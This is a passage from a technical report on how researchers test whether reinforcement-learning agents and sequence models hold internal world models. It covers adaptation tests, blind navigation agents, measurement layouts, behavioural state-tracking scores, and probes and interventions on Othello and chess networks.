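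Alver, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and Precup (2024) later fixed the memory problem in *Partial Models for Building Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents* by giving an agent separate models and stores of experience for different regions. When the reward changed in one region, the agent cleared and retrained only the part for that region. Versions of PlaNet and Dreamer modified in this way adapted well. The agents chose their regions by grouping states with similar rewards, which suits this test particularly well because the test changes the reward in one place.

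Agents still have difficulty adapting to changes in the dynamics. *Detecting is Easy, Adapting is Hard* (2026) describes a simulated walker's controller that performs well in its training conditions but becomes brittle when the dynamics change. In *Amortized Low-Rank Adaptation for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a comparison model had learned only from a Go1 robot running forwards. The researchers kept training it on data from the robot running backwards, but it never caught up.

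The LoCA test works only on agents that are still learning. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) notes that most deep-learning models can't learn once they are in use. A fixed policy would therefore fail the test regardless of what it knew. An investigator can still test a fixed policy if it takes the goal as an input or, like the recurrent network, has a memory that lets it adapt.

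### Blind agents that take shortcuts

An experimenter can also leave the reward in place and test whether the agent finds a better route than the one it has travelled. In a 1973 experiment, Emil Menzel carried a chimpanzee around an enclosure and let it see where food was hidden. Once free, the chimpanzee took shortcuts between the hiding places rather than retracing Menzel's path.

*Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents* (Wijmans, Savva and colleagues, 2023) describes a version of this experiment with recurrent networks in simulated houses. The agents had no camera or touch sensor and received only the goal's position and their own position and heading, all relative to where they started. The researchers used a model-free method to train them to reach the goal, then tested them in houses they had never visited.

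| Agent | Reached the goal | Path efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Blind agent | 95.1% | 62.9% |
| Wall-follower that is told which way to turn | 100% | 46.0% |
| Agent with a depth camera | 94.0% | 83.0% |

Path efficiency compares the agent's path with the shortest one and counts a failed attempt as zero. The blind agents spent most of their time near walls, but simple wall-following can't explain their efficiency, because the rule in the table was less efficient even though it was given the better direction at each wall. Agents without memory almost never reached the goal, and performance kept improving until the memory covered about 1,000 steps.

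To find out what the memory contained, the researchers copied it from one agent that had reached the goal and gave it to a second blind agent at the original starting point. The second agent had trained to use such memories but had never been in that house. Its path efficiency was 85.0%, and it did equally well travelling from the goal back to the start. It cut out the first agent's detours and took shortcuts through places the first agent had not visited.

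The memory accounts for only part of the improvement from 62.9% to 85.0%. With an empty memory, or one from an untrained recurrent network that had followed the same path, the second agent's efficiency was 13 points lower, at about 72%. The remaining nine points or so must come from other differences, such as the second agent's own training. Since the untrained network's memory of the same path didn't give the same benefit, the comparison shows that the first agent had learned to store something useful about the house.

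The agent may have a map, or it may have only a list of places to pass through, with the detours removed. An agent with such a list could travel in both directions, and would sometimes cross new ground by heading straight from one place to the next. Blocking the route after the first trip would better distinguish the two. Researchers have used detours in a similar way to test a network trained on taxi routes.

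Wijmans and colleagues also examined the agents' memory. A linear probe on the memory detected with 98% accuracy whether the agent had just hit something, although the agent had no collision sensor. A probe using only ten of the 3,072 neurons reached 96%. Another network used the memory to predict a floor plan of the area within 2.5 metres of the agent's path. On average, the predicted and actual plans overlapped on 32.5% of the total area they covered, compared with 12.5% when the network used an untrained agent's memory. The memory did not supply all the detail in the plans, because the network had also learned what houses are generally like.

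The researchers found no conclusive evidence of such a map in agents with a depth camera. They suggest that sight makes the task easy enough to solve in simpler ways. Both kinds of agent reach the goal about 95% of the time, so their success rates alone give no reason to expect this difference.

### Hidden objects

An agent may need to understand that hidden objects continue to exist, an ability psychologists call object permanence. *The Animal-AI Environment* (2023) presents a simulated arena for testing artificial agents with tasks from animal psychology. Its 900 tasks include a level in which rewards disappear behind other objects. Researchers can check whether a simple strategy would be enough to solve a task by comparing a trained agent with one that acts at random or follows hand-written rules.

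Suppose an agent watches food disappear behind one of two screens, which then look the same. If it reliably goes to the correct screen, its memory must depend on which one hides the food, by the same argument that puts a lower bound on a policy's memory. But this takes only one bit of memory. The agent could understand that the food is still there, or it could follow the rule "go to where food was last visible".

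A failure is also ambiguous, since the agent might forget the location or be unable to get around the screen. *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* (Burden, Voudouris and colleagues, 2023) addresses this by analysing many tasks together. Suppose an agent needs navigation, memory and object permanence to find hidden food, and fails if any one of them fails. If it succeeds in 90% of tasks that need only navigation, 90% of tasks that need only memory and 20% of tasks that need all three, its success rate for object permanence is about 0.2/(0.9 × 0.9), or 25%.

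Their method, called a measurement layout, also takes into account how demanding each task is. The chance that an agent copes with a hidden object is

memory performance × σ(O − n × t)

Here O is the agent's level of object permanence, n is the number of hiding places, and t is how long the object stays hidden. The function σ turns the difference between the agent's ability and the task's demand into a number between 0 and 1, which rises as ability increases relative to demand. The full layout has similar terms for vision, navigation, ramps, platforms and lava. The researchers initially assume little about the agent's abilities, then use Bayes' rule to find the levels that best explain its successes and failures.

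They first applied a simpler layout to 68 agents from the Animal-AI Olympics, an open competition held in the arena, using each agent's results on 69 tasks. The agent Juohmaru, which succeeded 54% of the time, did worse as the food got smaller and further away, as expected if its vision and navigation were limited. Another agent, sparklemotion, succeeded 36% of the time but showed no such pattern, so the method estimated that it had low abilities and more noise. For agents with success rates between 20% and 70%, the layout predicted results on new tasks better than each agent's average success rate did.

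Nobody knew those agents' real abilities, so the researchers also tested the method on 30 simulated agents. One team invented the agents and generated their results in hidden-object tasks, and another tried to work out each agent's abilities from the results alone. The second team described about 75% of the agents correctly. It was especially good at identifying agents that had object permanence but failed for another reason, such as difficulty with lava.

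However, the method could not identify the "fraudsters", agents that imitated object permanence with strategies such as going to where the reward was last visible. More results from similar tasks would not have helped, because these strategies and real object permanence lead to the same choices there. The experimenter needs tasks where they lead to different choices, such as hiding food in a cup and then moving the cup.

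The method can also misjudge an agent if the layout leaves out a feature that affects the agent's behaviour. One simulated agent had object permanence only in tasks with cups. The layout had no term for the type of task, so the team concluded that the agent lacked object permanence and was bad at platforms, which appeared in all the other hidden-object tasks. On a scale from 0 to 1, the typical error for object permanence was 0.28 across all 30 agents, but 0.13 for the 13 agents whose behaviour depended only on features in the layout.

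*Beyond the high score* (2025) later applied measurement layouts to groups of interacting agents, and *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) applied them to agents built from language models. The second paper reported ability profiles only for agents whose layout explained at least 35% of the variation in new results. For some agents, every model the researchers tried predicted worse than a simple baseline, so an ability profile would do little more than describe past scores.

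Tests can also underestimate an agent. *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers* (2025) gives the example of dogs, whose grasp of object permanence became clear only after researchers had measured it in several independent ways. *Agentic Cognitive Depth* (2026) uses the term "capability overstatement" for the opposite error, in which an agent passes a benchmark overall but falls short on a separate measure of the capability. For some capabilities of language-model agents, the paper recommends combining changes to the task with an examination of the model's internals, which could identify an agent that passes the behavioural tests without having the capability.

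## Testing whether a sequence model keeps track of the right state

A sequence model is a network trained to predict the next item in a sequence, as a language model predicts the next word. Researchers can train one on records of board-game moves or a taxi's turns without giving it the board or the map. To predict well, it has to infer the current board position or the taxi's location from the moves so far.

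A model that receives a destination and predicts a taxi's next turn is much like a goal-conditioned policy, with the turn as its action. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) propose two scores, based only on behaviour, for how well such a model keeps track of the state.

### Why legal moves prove little

A common test of a sequence model is whether the move to which it assigns the highest probability is legal. Vafa and colleagues show the weakness of this test with a game they call cumulative Connect-4. Two players drop discs into seven columns until every column is full, and a player may choose any column that still has room. A model that picks columns at random, regardless of the board, makes no illegal moves until a column fills up. If each column holds 1,000 discs, its next move is certain to be legal in over 99% of positions.

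If a model identified exactly the right set of possible next moves after every legal sequence, it would have recovered the rules completely. But a model can be right nearly all the time without coming close to recovering them, because two positions may allow the same moves for many turns before a move is legal in only one of them. In one pair of boards that the researchers describe, at least four moves are needed to tell the boards apart, and about 10²⁸ sequences of 29 moves are legal from both.

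### Compression and distinction

Suppose the corridor floor is dry, so that every move succeeds, and the robot may not drive into the end walls. Starting from cell 1, the sequences "right" and "right, right, left" both lead to cell 2, so the same continuations are legal after each. The compression score is the share of such pairs for which the model accepts the same continuations after both sequences.

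The sequences "right" and "right, right" lead to cells 2 and 3. Both buttons are legal in both cells, so the next move doesn't distinguish them. But "left, left" is legal from cell 3 and illegal from cell 2. Distinction recall is the share of such continuations that the model accepts after one sequence and rejects after the other. Among the continuations that the model accepts after only one of two sequences, distinction precision is the share that really are legal from only one of the two states.

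Both scores are based on the Myhill–Nerode theorem, described earlier. An investigator needs both, because a model that accepted every sequence would score perfectly on compression but zero on distinction recall.

Sequence models give almost every move some probability, so the researchers set a threshold of 1% for counting a move as accepted. To measure compression, they sampled 30 continuations after the first sequence in each pair and checked whether the model accepted them after the second. The pair failed if the model rejected any of them.

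### Taxi rides in Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues represented each taxi journey in Manhattan as an origin and a destination followed by a list of compass directions. Their street map has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. They trained one model on the shortest routes, another on the shortest routes after adding random delays to the streets, and a third on random walks. A state consists of the taxi's current intersection and its destination.

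| Training routes | Legal next turn | Probe finds the intersection | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest with delays | 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The figures for legal turns are rounded, and no model was perfect. Given origins and destinations that it had not seen together in training, the first model produced the shortest route 97% of the time, yet its compression score was only 0.10. The random-walk model distinguished different states almost perfectly, but in half of the tests it failed to treat two routes to the same state alike. When the researchers compared only the next turn after each route, its compression score was 1.00, so the failures appeared only in longer continuations.

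The researchers also tried to draw the map implied by each model's routes. Their algorithm used real streets and added an imaginary one only when a route required it. The random-walk model's map included streets labelled north-west that ran east, and others that would have needed flyovers. To check whether occasional slips could explain this, they added random errors to correct routes at the same rate as the model's. The resulting map was much closer to the real one.

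Detours had a large effect on the models trained on shortest routes. When the researchers replaced 1% of the first model's turns with random legal ones, the share of valid journeys fell from 99% to 69%. Its training routes averaged just under 40 turns, so only about a third of journeys would have included a replacement, and most of those must have failed. When they replaced 10% of turns, 8% of journeys were valid. The random-walk model, whose training included a lot of wandering, still completed 74% of journeys when the researchers replaced three-quarters of its turns.

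### Othello and logic puzzles

Training data mattered just as much in Othello. Vafa and colleagues tested two existing models, one trained on championship games and the other on synthetic games. The championship model had a compression score of 0.00 and a distinction recall of 0.27, while the synthetic model scored 0.98 and 1.00. When the researchers replaced 10% of moves with random legal ones, the championship model completed 5% of games legally and the synthetic model 97%. The synthetic model's high scores show that a network can do well on these measures without being given the rules.

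They also gave language models puzzles about three people in three seats. The state is the set of seating arrangements that the clues leave possible. For example, "A is two seats away from B" and "C is in seat 2" leave the same two arrangements, so any further clue consistent with the first clue must also be consistent with the second. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had enough clues to fix the seating, but its compression score was 0.21. The highest compression score was 0.53, for Qwen 1.5 (110B), and no model's distinction recall was above 0.57. These scores are for models available in 2024 and don't show what current ones can do.

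### The threshold and the known rules

The 1% threshold considerably affects the results. This table gives the random-walk taxi model's scores at other thresholds, from a smaller set of tests.

| Lowest probability that counts as accepting a turn | Compression | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.16 | 1.00 |
| 1% | 0.46 | 1.00 |
| 0.01% | 0.79 | 0.97 |
| 0.0001% | 0.99 | 0.11 |

At the lowest threshold, the model accepts nearly everything, so it no longer distinguishes between states. Vafa and colleagues correctly conclude that none of their taxi models recovers the map at any threshold, but at 0.01% the random-walk model looks much better than its headline score of 0.50 suggests. The models trained on shortest routes still do badly at that threshold, with compression scores of 0.36 or less.

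Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, call the threshold ad hoc and avoid it by considering only the model's most likely move. They trained 24 chess models and had a program play against each one, using only legal moves to try to provoke an illegal reply. Every model eventually made illegal moves, including those whose moves were legal up to 99.98% of the time in ordinary games.

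Some models looked reliable only because they rarely left familiar positions. Against a model trained on 16 million human games, the strongest attack succeeded about 39% of the time after openings from the training data, but 86% of the time after 60 random legal moves. Many models also became very unreliable once a game went beyond 150 moves, the length of the longest games in their training data. Whether a move is legal shouldn't depend on how long the game has lasted, so these models had not learned the rules in a general form.

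This method shows that a model can fail, but a single illegal move doesn't show how much of the board the model had lost track of. The investigator still has to know the rules. The scores of Vafa and colleagues also assume that the system is a finite automaton, meaning that it has a finite number of states and each move from a given state leads to exactly one next state. The slippery corridor isn't a finite automaton, because a list of button presses doesn't determine which cell the robot is in. Balogh and Jelasity need only a way to list the legal moves after any sequence, so their method extends to systems with infinitely many states.

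### Does a patchy map count as a map?

In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined the activations of the random-walk taxi model and concluded that it contains a faithful map after all. They could identify the taxi's current intersection with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of intersections. In 89% of cases, linear probes also correctly predicted which intersection a legal turn would lead to. When they changed the activations so that the taxi's encoded position was next to its destination, the model usually chose the correct turn from there.

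They attribute the illegal turns to the model losing track of the taxi's position. The network represents thousands of intersections with overlapping patterns of activation, and when the signal for the true position weakens, the network can act as though the taxi were somewhere else. This happens mostly on long journeys, while the taxi is still far from its destination. Journeys in the map-drawing test typically started 32 turns from the destination, compared with nine in training. The control with random errors doesn't rule out this explanation, because errors from losing track of the position are not scattered at random.

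The compression score is affected by the same weakness. Beckmann and colleagues examined 146 pairs of routes, 94 of which failed the test. They found that the model had the right intersection at the end of both routes in every pair, and that the mistakes came in the continuations. When they kept the routes fixed but moved the destination from at most four turns away to more than 60, the score fell from 0.98 to 0.17.

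Part of this fall would occur even if the model made mistakes at a constant rate. The continuations were typically 17 turns long for the nearest destinations and 85 for the farthest, so 30 of them contain about 500 and 2,550 turns respectively. If a model treated the two routes alike on 99.9% of turns, and its errors were independent, it would pass 60% of the short tests and only 8% of the long ones. In the experiment, the rate of illegal turns also rose, from 0.06 per thousand for the nearest destinations to 9.18 for the farthest.

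Strengthening the signal for the correct position throughout the test raised the compression score from 0.52 to 0.69. So errors in tracking the position cause some of the model's failures, but either the correction was incomplete or something else causes the rest.

The models trained on shortest routes seem to have poor maps. Beckmann and colleagues compared activations with the average for each intersection and, by the same standard of 90% accuracy, could identify only 13% of intersections in one model and 17% in the other. The earlier study had instead trained a probe on the final layer, and it found the right intersection in over 90% of examples from such models. In this case, the behavioural scores were a better sign that the models would fail on detours than the original probes were.

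Longer training improves the scores. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) trained networks on the random walks for six passes through the data instead of one. A standard network reached a compression score of 0.65 and completed 85% of journeys with frequent detours. A network that also learned to predict its own next internal state scored 0.71 and completed 95%. But a third network, trained to predict several turns at once, scored only 0.32 and still completed 87%, so a low compression score doesn't always mean a model handles detours badly.

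Whether a patchy map is good enough depends on its use. Someone who wants directions needs the taxi to arrive, and a model with a good map that loses its place will fail them just as a model with no map would. Someone who wants to repair the model needs to know which problem it has, and the compression score doesn't distinguish between them.

### What a model learns most readily

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) instead test how a model generalises when it learns a new task from a few examples. One of their environments is a dry corridor with five cells, like the one above except that the agent may also stay where it is. They give each cell a random label, 0 or 1, and train the model further on 100 sequences of moves, each paired with the label of the cell where it ends. Then they look at the labels the model predicts for new sequences. If the model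 had learned to represent the sequences in terms of cells, it would predict the same label for any two that ended in the same cell.

The researchers repeat this with 100 sets of labels and calculate two scores, on which 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. One measures whether the model gives the same label to sequences that end in the same state, and the other measures whether it treats different states differently. Vafa and colleagues call the method an inductive bias probe, but unlike the other probes in this report, it doesn't read activations. It requires permission to train the model further, which an outside investigator may not have.

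A transformer, the type of network used in most language models, always made legal moves in the corridor but scored 0.48 and 0.68. An LSTM, an older recurrent type of network, scored 0.78 and 0.92. In Othello, a transformer trained on 20 million games scored 0.70 and 0.62. This was no better than an identical network without that training, which scored 0.71 and 0.84.

However, the Othello training had clearly taught the network something useful. When the researchers trained both networks to judge which colour had more tiles on the board, the one that had learned Othello was right 95.6% of the time and the other 75.4%. The two earlier scores evidently miss some of what a network has learned about the board.

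Part of the explanation may be that the models group positions with the same legal moves. They were more likely to give two boards the same label if both allowed the same next moves. When a model learned to reconstruct the board, it often got some tiles wrong but still produced a board with the right legal moves. Beckmann and colleagues found similar grouping in the taxi model. There, it limits the errors caused by confusing two intersections, because a turn that is legal at one is often legal at the other.

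In the best-known experiment in the 2025 paper, a transformer trained on 10 million simulated solar systems predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly. Vafa and colleagues then trained it to predict the gravitational force on each planet, which Newton's law makes proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. They searched for the formula that best described its predictions and found a different one for each of five samples of solar systems. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. When a simple method made the predictions from the true masses, positions and velocities, the search found Newton's law in all five samples.

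They also ran a small version of the test on three language models from 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received a planet's positions at 450 points in time and the force at ten of those points, without being told that the force values were forces. Most of their predictions for the other points were poor.

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) argues that the transformer failed partly because of how the positions were encoded. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, so the network had to learn from scratch which bins were next to each other. Liu and colleagues gave their own networks the coordinates as ordinary numbers, with some noise added during training. When a network had access to only the last two positions, a linear probe could recover the force from its activations almost perfectly. With 100 positions, the probe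 recovered the force less well but recovered the dimensions of the planet's elliptical orbit almost perfectly.

The second network appears to predict as Johannes Kepler did, by fitting an ellipse and following it, and its predictions over longer periods were better. A network can therefore fail a test for Newton's laws because it has a different, accurate model of the same orbits. The investigator has to specify a model in advance, and failure shows only that the network doesn't generalise according to that model. However, Liu and colleagues' evidence comes from probes, so it doesn't show that the first network would use the force correctly in a new task.

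### Using the scores on a trained policy

Both scores of the 2024 study need changes before they can measure a reinforcement-learning policy, mainly because a policy avoids bad actions as well as impossible ones. Championship Othello players and taxis on the shortest route also avoid bad moves, so models that imitate them may reject a move because it is illegal or because it is bad. For a policy trained on reward, the investigator should therefore compare its choices with the best actions in each state instead of the legal ones.

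Compression then means that a policy with the same goal should act in the same way after any two histories that lead to the same state. This tests only policies with memory, because a policy that sees the full state and remembers nothing receives the same input in both cases and passes automatically. A policy can also fail the test without losing any reward. If two routes to the charger are equally short, for example, it could take one after some histories and the other after the rest. To count a difference as a mistake, the investigator has to show that one of the actions is worse.

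Distinction depends even more on the task. The corridor robot presses "right" in every cell, so its distinction recall would be zero although its policy is optimal. Varying the goal solves this problem. Suppose a robot without sensors starts in cell 1 of the dry corridor, and an operator chooses its first few moves before asking it to go to cell 3. It should go right from cell 2 and left from cell 4, so it needs to have kept track of its position. With enough goals, every pair of cells requires different actions for at least one goal.

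If the robot passed both tests after every possible history, its memory would have to change correctly with each move. In a dry corridor, that amounts to knowing where every move leads. On a slippery floor, a robot with a sensor could pass both tests without knowing the probability that a move succeeds.

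## What probes found inside Othello and chess networks

The network trained on synthetic Othello games passed the behavioural tests almost perfectly, so it must distinguish nearly all the positions that the rules distinguish. Those tests do not show how the network stores a position or uses what it stores. Researchers have trained probes on its activations to find out, and have done the same with several chess networks.

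How these networks were trained affects what a probe can show. Some learned only to predict the next move in recorded games, while others learned to win through reinforcement learning.

| Network | What it learned from | Reinforcement learning? | Receives the position as input? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Othello-GPT | Lists of moves | No | No |
| Chess language models | Written records of games | No | No |
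| AlphaZero | Games against itself | Yes | Yes |
| Leela Chess Zero | Self-play games | Yes | Yes |

Researchers have probed AlphaZero and Leela for things their input doesn't directly encode, such as threats and future moves. Finding the positions of the pieces inside these networks would prove little, because the input already includes those positions.

### What a probe's accuracy shows

To train a probe, a researcher fixes the network's weights, runs the network on many games, and records its activations after each move. The researcher also records the correct answer to a question about each position, such as whether a particular Othello square is empty or holds a black or white disc. The probe learns to predict the answer from the activations, and the researcher tests it on new games.

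At each layer, Othello-GPT's activations are a list of 512 numbers. A linear probe scores each possible answer with a weighted sum of those numbers and chooses the answer with the highest score. A nonlinear probe first passes the numbers through a small layer of artificial neurons, so it can combine them in more complicated ways.

High probe accuracy shows that the answer can be worked out from the activations, but the probe may be doing most of the computation. The list of moves determines the whole Othello board. If the activations only preserved that list, a powerful enough probe could learn the rules of Othello from its training examples and calculate the board from the moves.

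In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to measure this problem. They studied probes that identify parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, a language model. For their control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. ELMo could not have learned these labels because they were made up afterwards, so a probe could succeed only by memorising them. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

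| Probe | Parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Nonlinear, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Nonlinear, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe was barely more accurate than the linear one on the real task but much better at memorising. Selectivity can also change how layers compare. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, but more selective on the second. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer may simply make it easier to identify the word itself.

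A control task can't show whether the network uses the information. To test this, researchers change the activations so that the probe gives a different answer, then check whether the network's output changes accordingly.

### A board inside a move predictor

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8×8 board. Each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another disc of its own colour. The trapped discs then change colour. Discs stay on their squares but can change colour many times.

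Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained Othello-GPT to predict the next move from the moves so far. Each move was given as a symbol for one of the 60 squares that are empty at the start, and the network received neither the rules nor the board. One version was trained on 20 million games of random legal moves and the other on about 140,000 championship games. The network's top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time for the version trained on random games and 5.17% for the championship version, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network.

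Memorising games can't explain this. The researchers trained another network after removing every game that opened with the move C5, a quarter of all possible games. It still predicted illegal moves only 0.02% of the time in games it had never seen.

They then trained probes to read the contents of each square. The table gives the lowest error rate at any layer. A probe that always answered "empty" would be wrong 47% of the time.

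| Network | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Championship | 23.6% | 9.4% |
| Synthetic | 20.4% | 1.7% |

The nonlinear probe did far better on the trained networks than on the untrained one, so the probe's capacity to learn can't explain the difference. But an error rate of 1.7% still means about one wrong square per board, and 9.4% means about six.

To test whether the network uses this board, Li and colleagues picked a square and adjusted the activations in small steps until the probe's output for that square changed, for example from white to black. They had to repeat this at several layers because later layers also use activations that still reflect the original board.

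The researchers compared the legal moves on the altered board with the same number of the network's most likely moves. They counted each illegal move included and each legal move left out as an error, so one wrong move produced two errors. Measured against the altered board, the network's predictions averaged 0.12 errors with the intervention and 2.68 without it. The intervention worked just as well on positions that no legal game can reach, where the network could not have memorised the right moves. The averages there were 0.06 errors with the intervention and 2.59 without it.

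Li and colleagues also used interventions to find out which squares affected each prediction. In the synthetic network, these were almost exactly the squares that made the move legal. Many other squares mattered in the championship network, as one would expect if it had learned to imitate good play.

Vafa and colleagues' behavioural scores establish that the synthetic network distinguishes positions. The probes and interventions also show that it represents the board square by square and uses that representation to predict moves. They are more informative about the championship network, whose low behavioural scores were ambiguous because it may reject a legal move for being bad. The probe results suggest that it represents most of the board, though less accurately than the synthetic network does.

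### Mine or yours

Because the linear probes did so badly, Li and colleagues concluded that the network stored the board in a nonlinear form. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the linear probes had done badly because they were trained to predict whether a disc was black or white. When they trained a linear probe to predict whether a disc belonged to the player whose turn it was, the probe was right up to 99.6% of the time.

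Anyone who knows whose turn it is can convert "mine" and "yours" into black and white, but a linear probe can't. A disc is black if it is "mine" on black's turn or "yours" on white's turn, so the same activations would have to count as evidence for black on one turn and for white on the next. A weighted sum can't do this. A linear probe for colours can therefore identify the empty squares, about half the total, but does no better than chance on the rest. It would be right about three-quarters of the time, which is the accuracy Nanda and colleagues measured.

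The simpler code also made it easier to intervene. To change a disc from "yours" to "mine", the researchers added a fixed list of numbers, taken from the probe, to the activations at each layer. The network then made 0.10 errors on average, compared with 2.72 without the intervention. Erasing a disc the same way left 0.02 errors on average. The network also represented which discs the latest move had flipped, and removing that signal shifted its predictions towards those for the board without the flip.

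A researcher who tried only linear probes for colour would have missed nearly all of this. Vafa and colleagues point out that their tests don't have this weakness, because they depend only on whether two sequences lead to the same state, not on how anyone describes that state.

Nanda and colleagues also found signs that the network doesn't always rely on the board. They compared the earliest layer at which a probe could read the whole board correctly with the earliest at which the network had found all the legal moves. From about the middle of the game, the network sometimes found the moves at an earlier layer, and this became more common towards the end. By then, most empty squares are legal moves, so a rough rule about a square's neighbours may be enough. The board still mattered, since interventions late in the game reduced the average number of errors from 1.99 to 0.11. The network may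 have more than one way of finding legal moves.

### One model or many local rules?

A person can work out the board by replaying the game one move at a time, but Othello-GPT has to do it in far fewer steps, because it has only eight layers and a game can last 60 moves. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, found that a linear probe could read the board even from a network with a single layer.

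One explanation is that the network applies many local rules at once. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes a neuron that earlier researchers had found in the second layer. If the latest move is A4 and there are discs on B4 and C4, the neuron marks B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. This is only a heuristic, because it doesn't depend on who owned the discs on B4 and C4, or on whether there is a disc on D4 to complete the line. Other neurons have to correct it when it is wrong.

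An ordinary Othello program would apply one rule for flipping discs everywhere. If the network instead has thousands of rules for particular squares, it may not have learned how flipping works in general, and it could fail on combinations its rules don't cover.

Singh and colleagues measured how much of the network fits this description. For each neuron, they trained a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions about the board, to predict its activity. In the sixth layer, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation in activity for 913 of the 2,048 neurons. The network still predicted legal moves accurately when the researchers replaced such neurons with their trees, but its performance dropped sharply when they removed the neurons instead.

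Singh and colleagues also tested individual rules. A move to a given square can be legal for several reasons, such as a line of discs along a diagonal or along a row. They silenced the neurons whose trees matched one of these patterns, then compared positions where that pattern made the move legal with positions where a different pattern did. For squares outside the centre of the board, the move lost over 99% of its probability in 7.7% of positions with the matching pattern and in 0.8% of the others. The neurons thus had roughly the effect their rules predicted, but the network still gave the move a substantial probability in most positions. Singh and colleagues conclude that other mechanisms must contribute. They cite Maar's work on circuits that carry changes of ownership forward through the game and that short rules can't describe.

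A network can use local rules and still compute an accurate board. Its first half may combine many rough rules to work out the board, which the second half then uses to find legal moves. The interventions on impossible positions tested only the second half, because the researchers wrote the altered board directly into the activations. Testing the first half requires giving the network unusual sequences of moves. When Vafa and colleagues did this, the network trained on synthetic games did well, while the one trained on championship games usually failed.

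### Retests with stricter comparisons

An untrained network is only one possible baseline for a probe. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, asks how well one could predict the answer from simple facts about the input and calls this the floor. The ceiling is the best that anyone could do with the full input. Garg then calculates how much of the gap a probe closes:

(probe accuracy − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

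For Othello, the floor is the 80% of squares identified correctly by a model that records which player placed each disc but does not compute flips. The ceiling is 100%, because the moves determine the board. Garg's linear probe for black and white was 74% accurate, below the floor, so its accuracy is not evidence that the network tracks flips. A nonlinear probe closed 45% of the gap between floor and ceiling. The linear probe for "mine" and "yours" was 99% accurate and closed 92% of the gap above its floor of 81%.

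Garg concludes that disc placement accounts for much of the evidence for a black-and-white board, but this conclusion depends on the probe. Closing 45% of the gap corresponds to an accuracy of 89%. The best nonlinear probe of Li and colleagues reached 98.3%, which would close about 92% of the same gap. The two studies may not be exactly comparable, but the difference illustrates that a low score can be due to the probe.

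In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) tried to avoid probes. They trained seven language models on Othello, including GPT-2, Llama 2 and Mistral, then looked for a linear mapping that would align one model's activations with another's. After this mapping, the similarity between models ranged from 69% to 97%. Yuan and Søgaard regard this as stronger evidence that the models represent the board than the earlier probes provided.

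The comparison doesn't support such a strong conclusion, because two models can resemble each other without either representing the board. The compared models had each learned from only 20,000 games. On synthetic games, the most similar pair, Bart and Mistral, had a similarity score of 97%, although both predicted an illegal move about a third of the time. With the full set of synthetic games, all seven models predicted a single move almost perfectly, but their error rates rose to 3–6% when they had to produce two moves at a time.

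### Chess positions without a probe

A chess network's output alone can show a good deal about how it represents the board. In *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking*, Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues (2022) trained a language model on games in which each move is written as a starting square and an ending square. After some moves, they gave the model a starting square and had it predict the ending square. If a bishop is on f1 and the model, given f1, predicts only squares that the bishop could reach, it has probably kept track of the bishop.

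Researchers can give the network the starting square of any piece that can move, including one that the player left alone, and test where it predicts that piece could go. The test requires no second network, so there is no risk that a probe has learned the answer by itself. But the output doesn't always identify the piece, because a queen on f1 could move to the same squares as a bishop. The test also provides no information about a piece that can't move.

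With enough training games, the model nearly always predicted legal moves. Li and colleagues took the idea for their Othello study from this work, which they describe as strong evidence that the model represents the board. They also wanted to explain what form the representation takes.

Adam Karvonen's *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (2024) took the same step in chess, using a network that had learned to predict the next character in written records of human games. Linear probes could recover the board position from the network's activations, and when Karvonen edited the position represented there, the network's moves changed to suit the new one.

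The network also estimated the players' skill, which helps to predict their moves. Karvonen compared its activations in strong players' games with those in weak players' games, and used the difference to make it play as though the players were stronger. This increased its win rate by up to 2.6 times. The gain was largest in games that began with random moves, which may have led the network to predict weak moves.

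Someone who watched only the network's ordinary games would therefore have underestimated its ability. It was trained to predict the players' moves, not to win, and a network that predicts weak players well has to play weak moves. A similar problem could affect any measure that assumes an agent is doing its best.

### Chess concepts in AlphaZero

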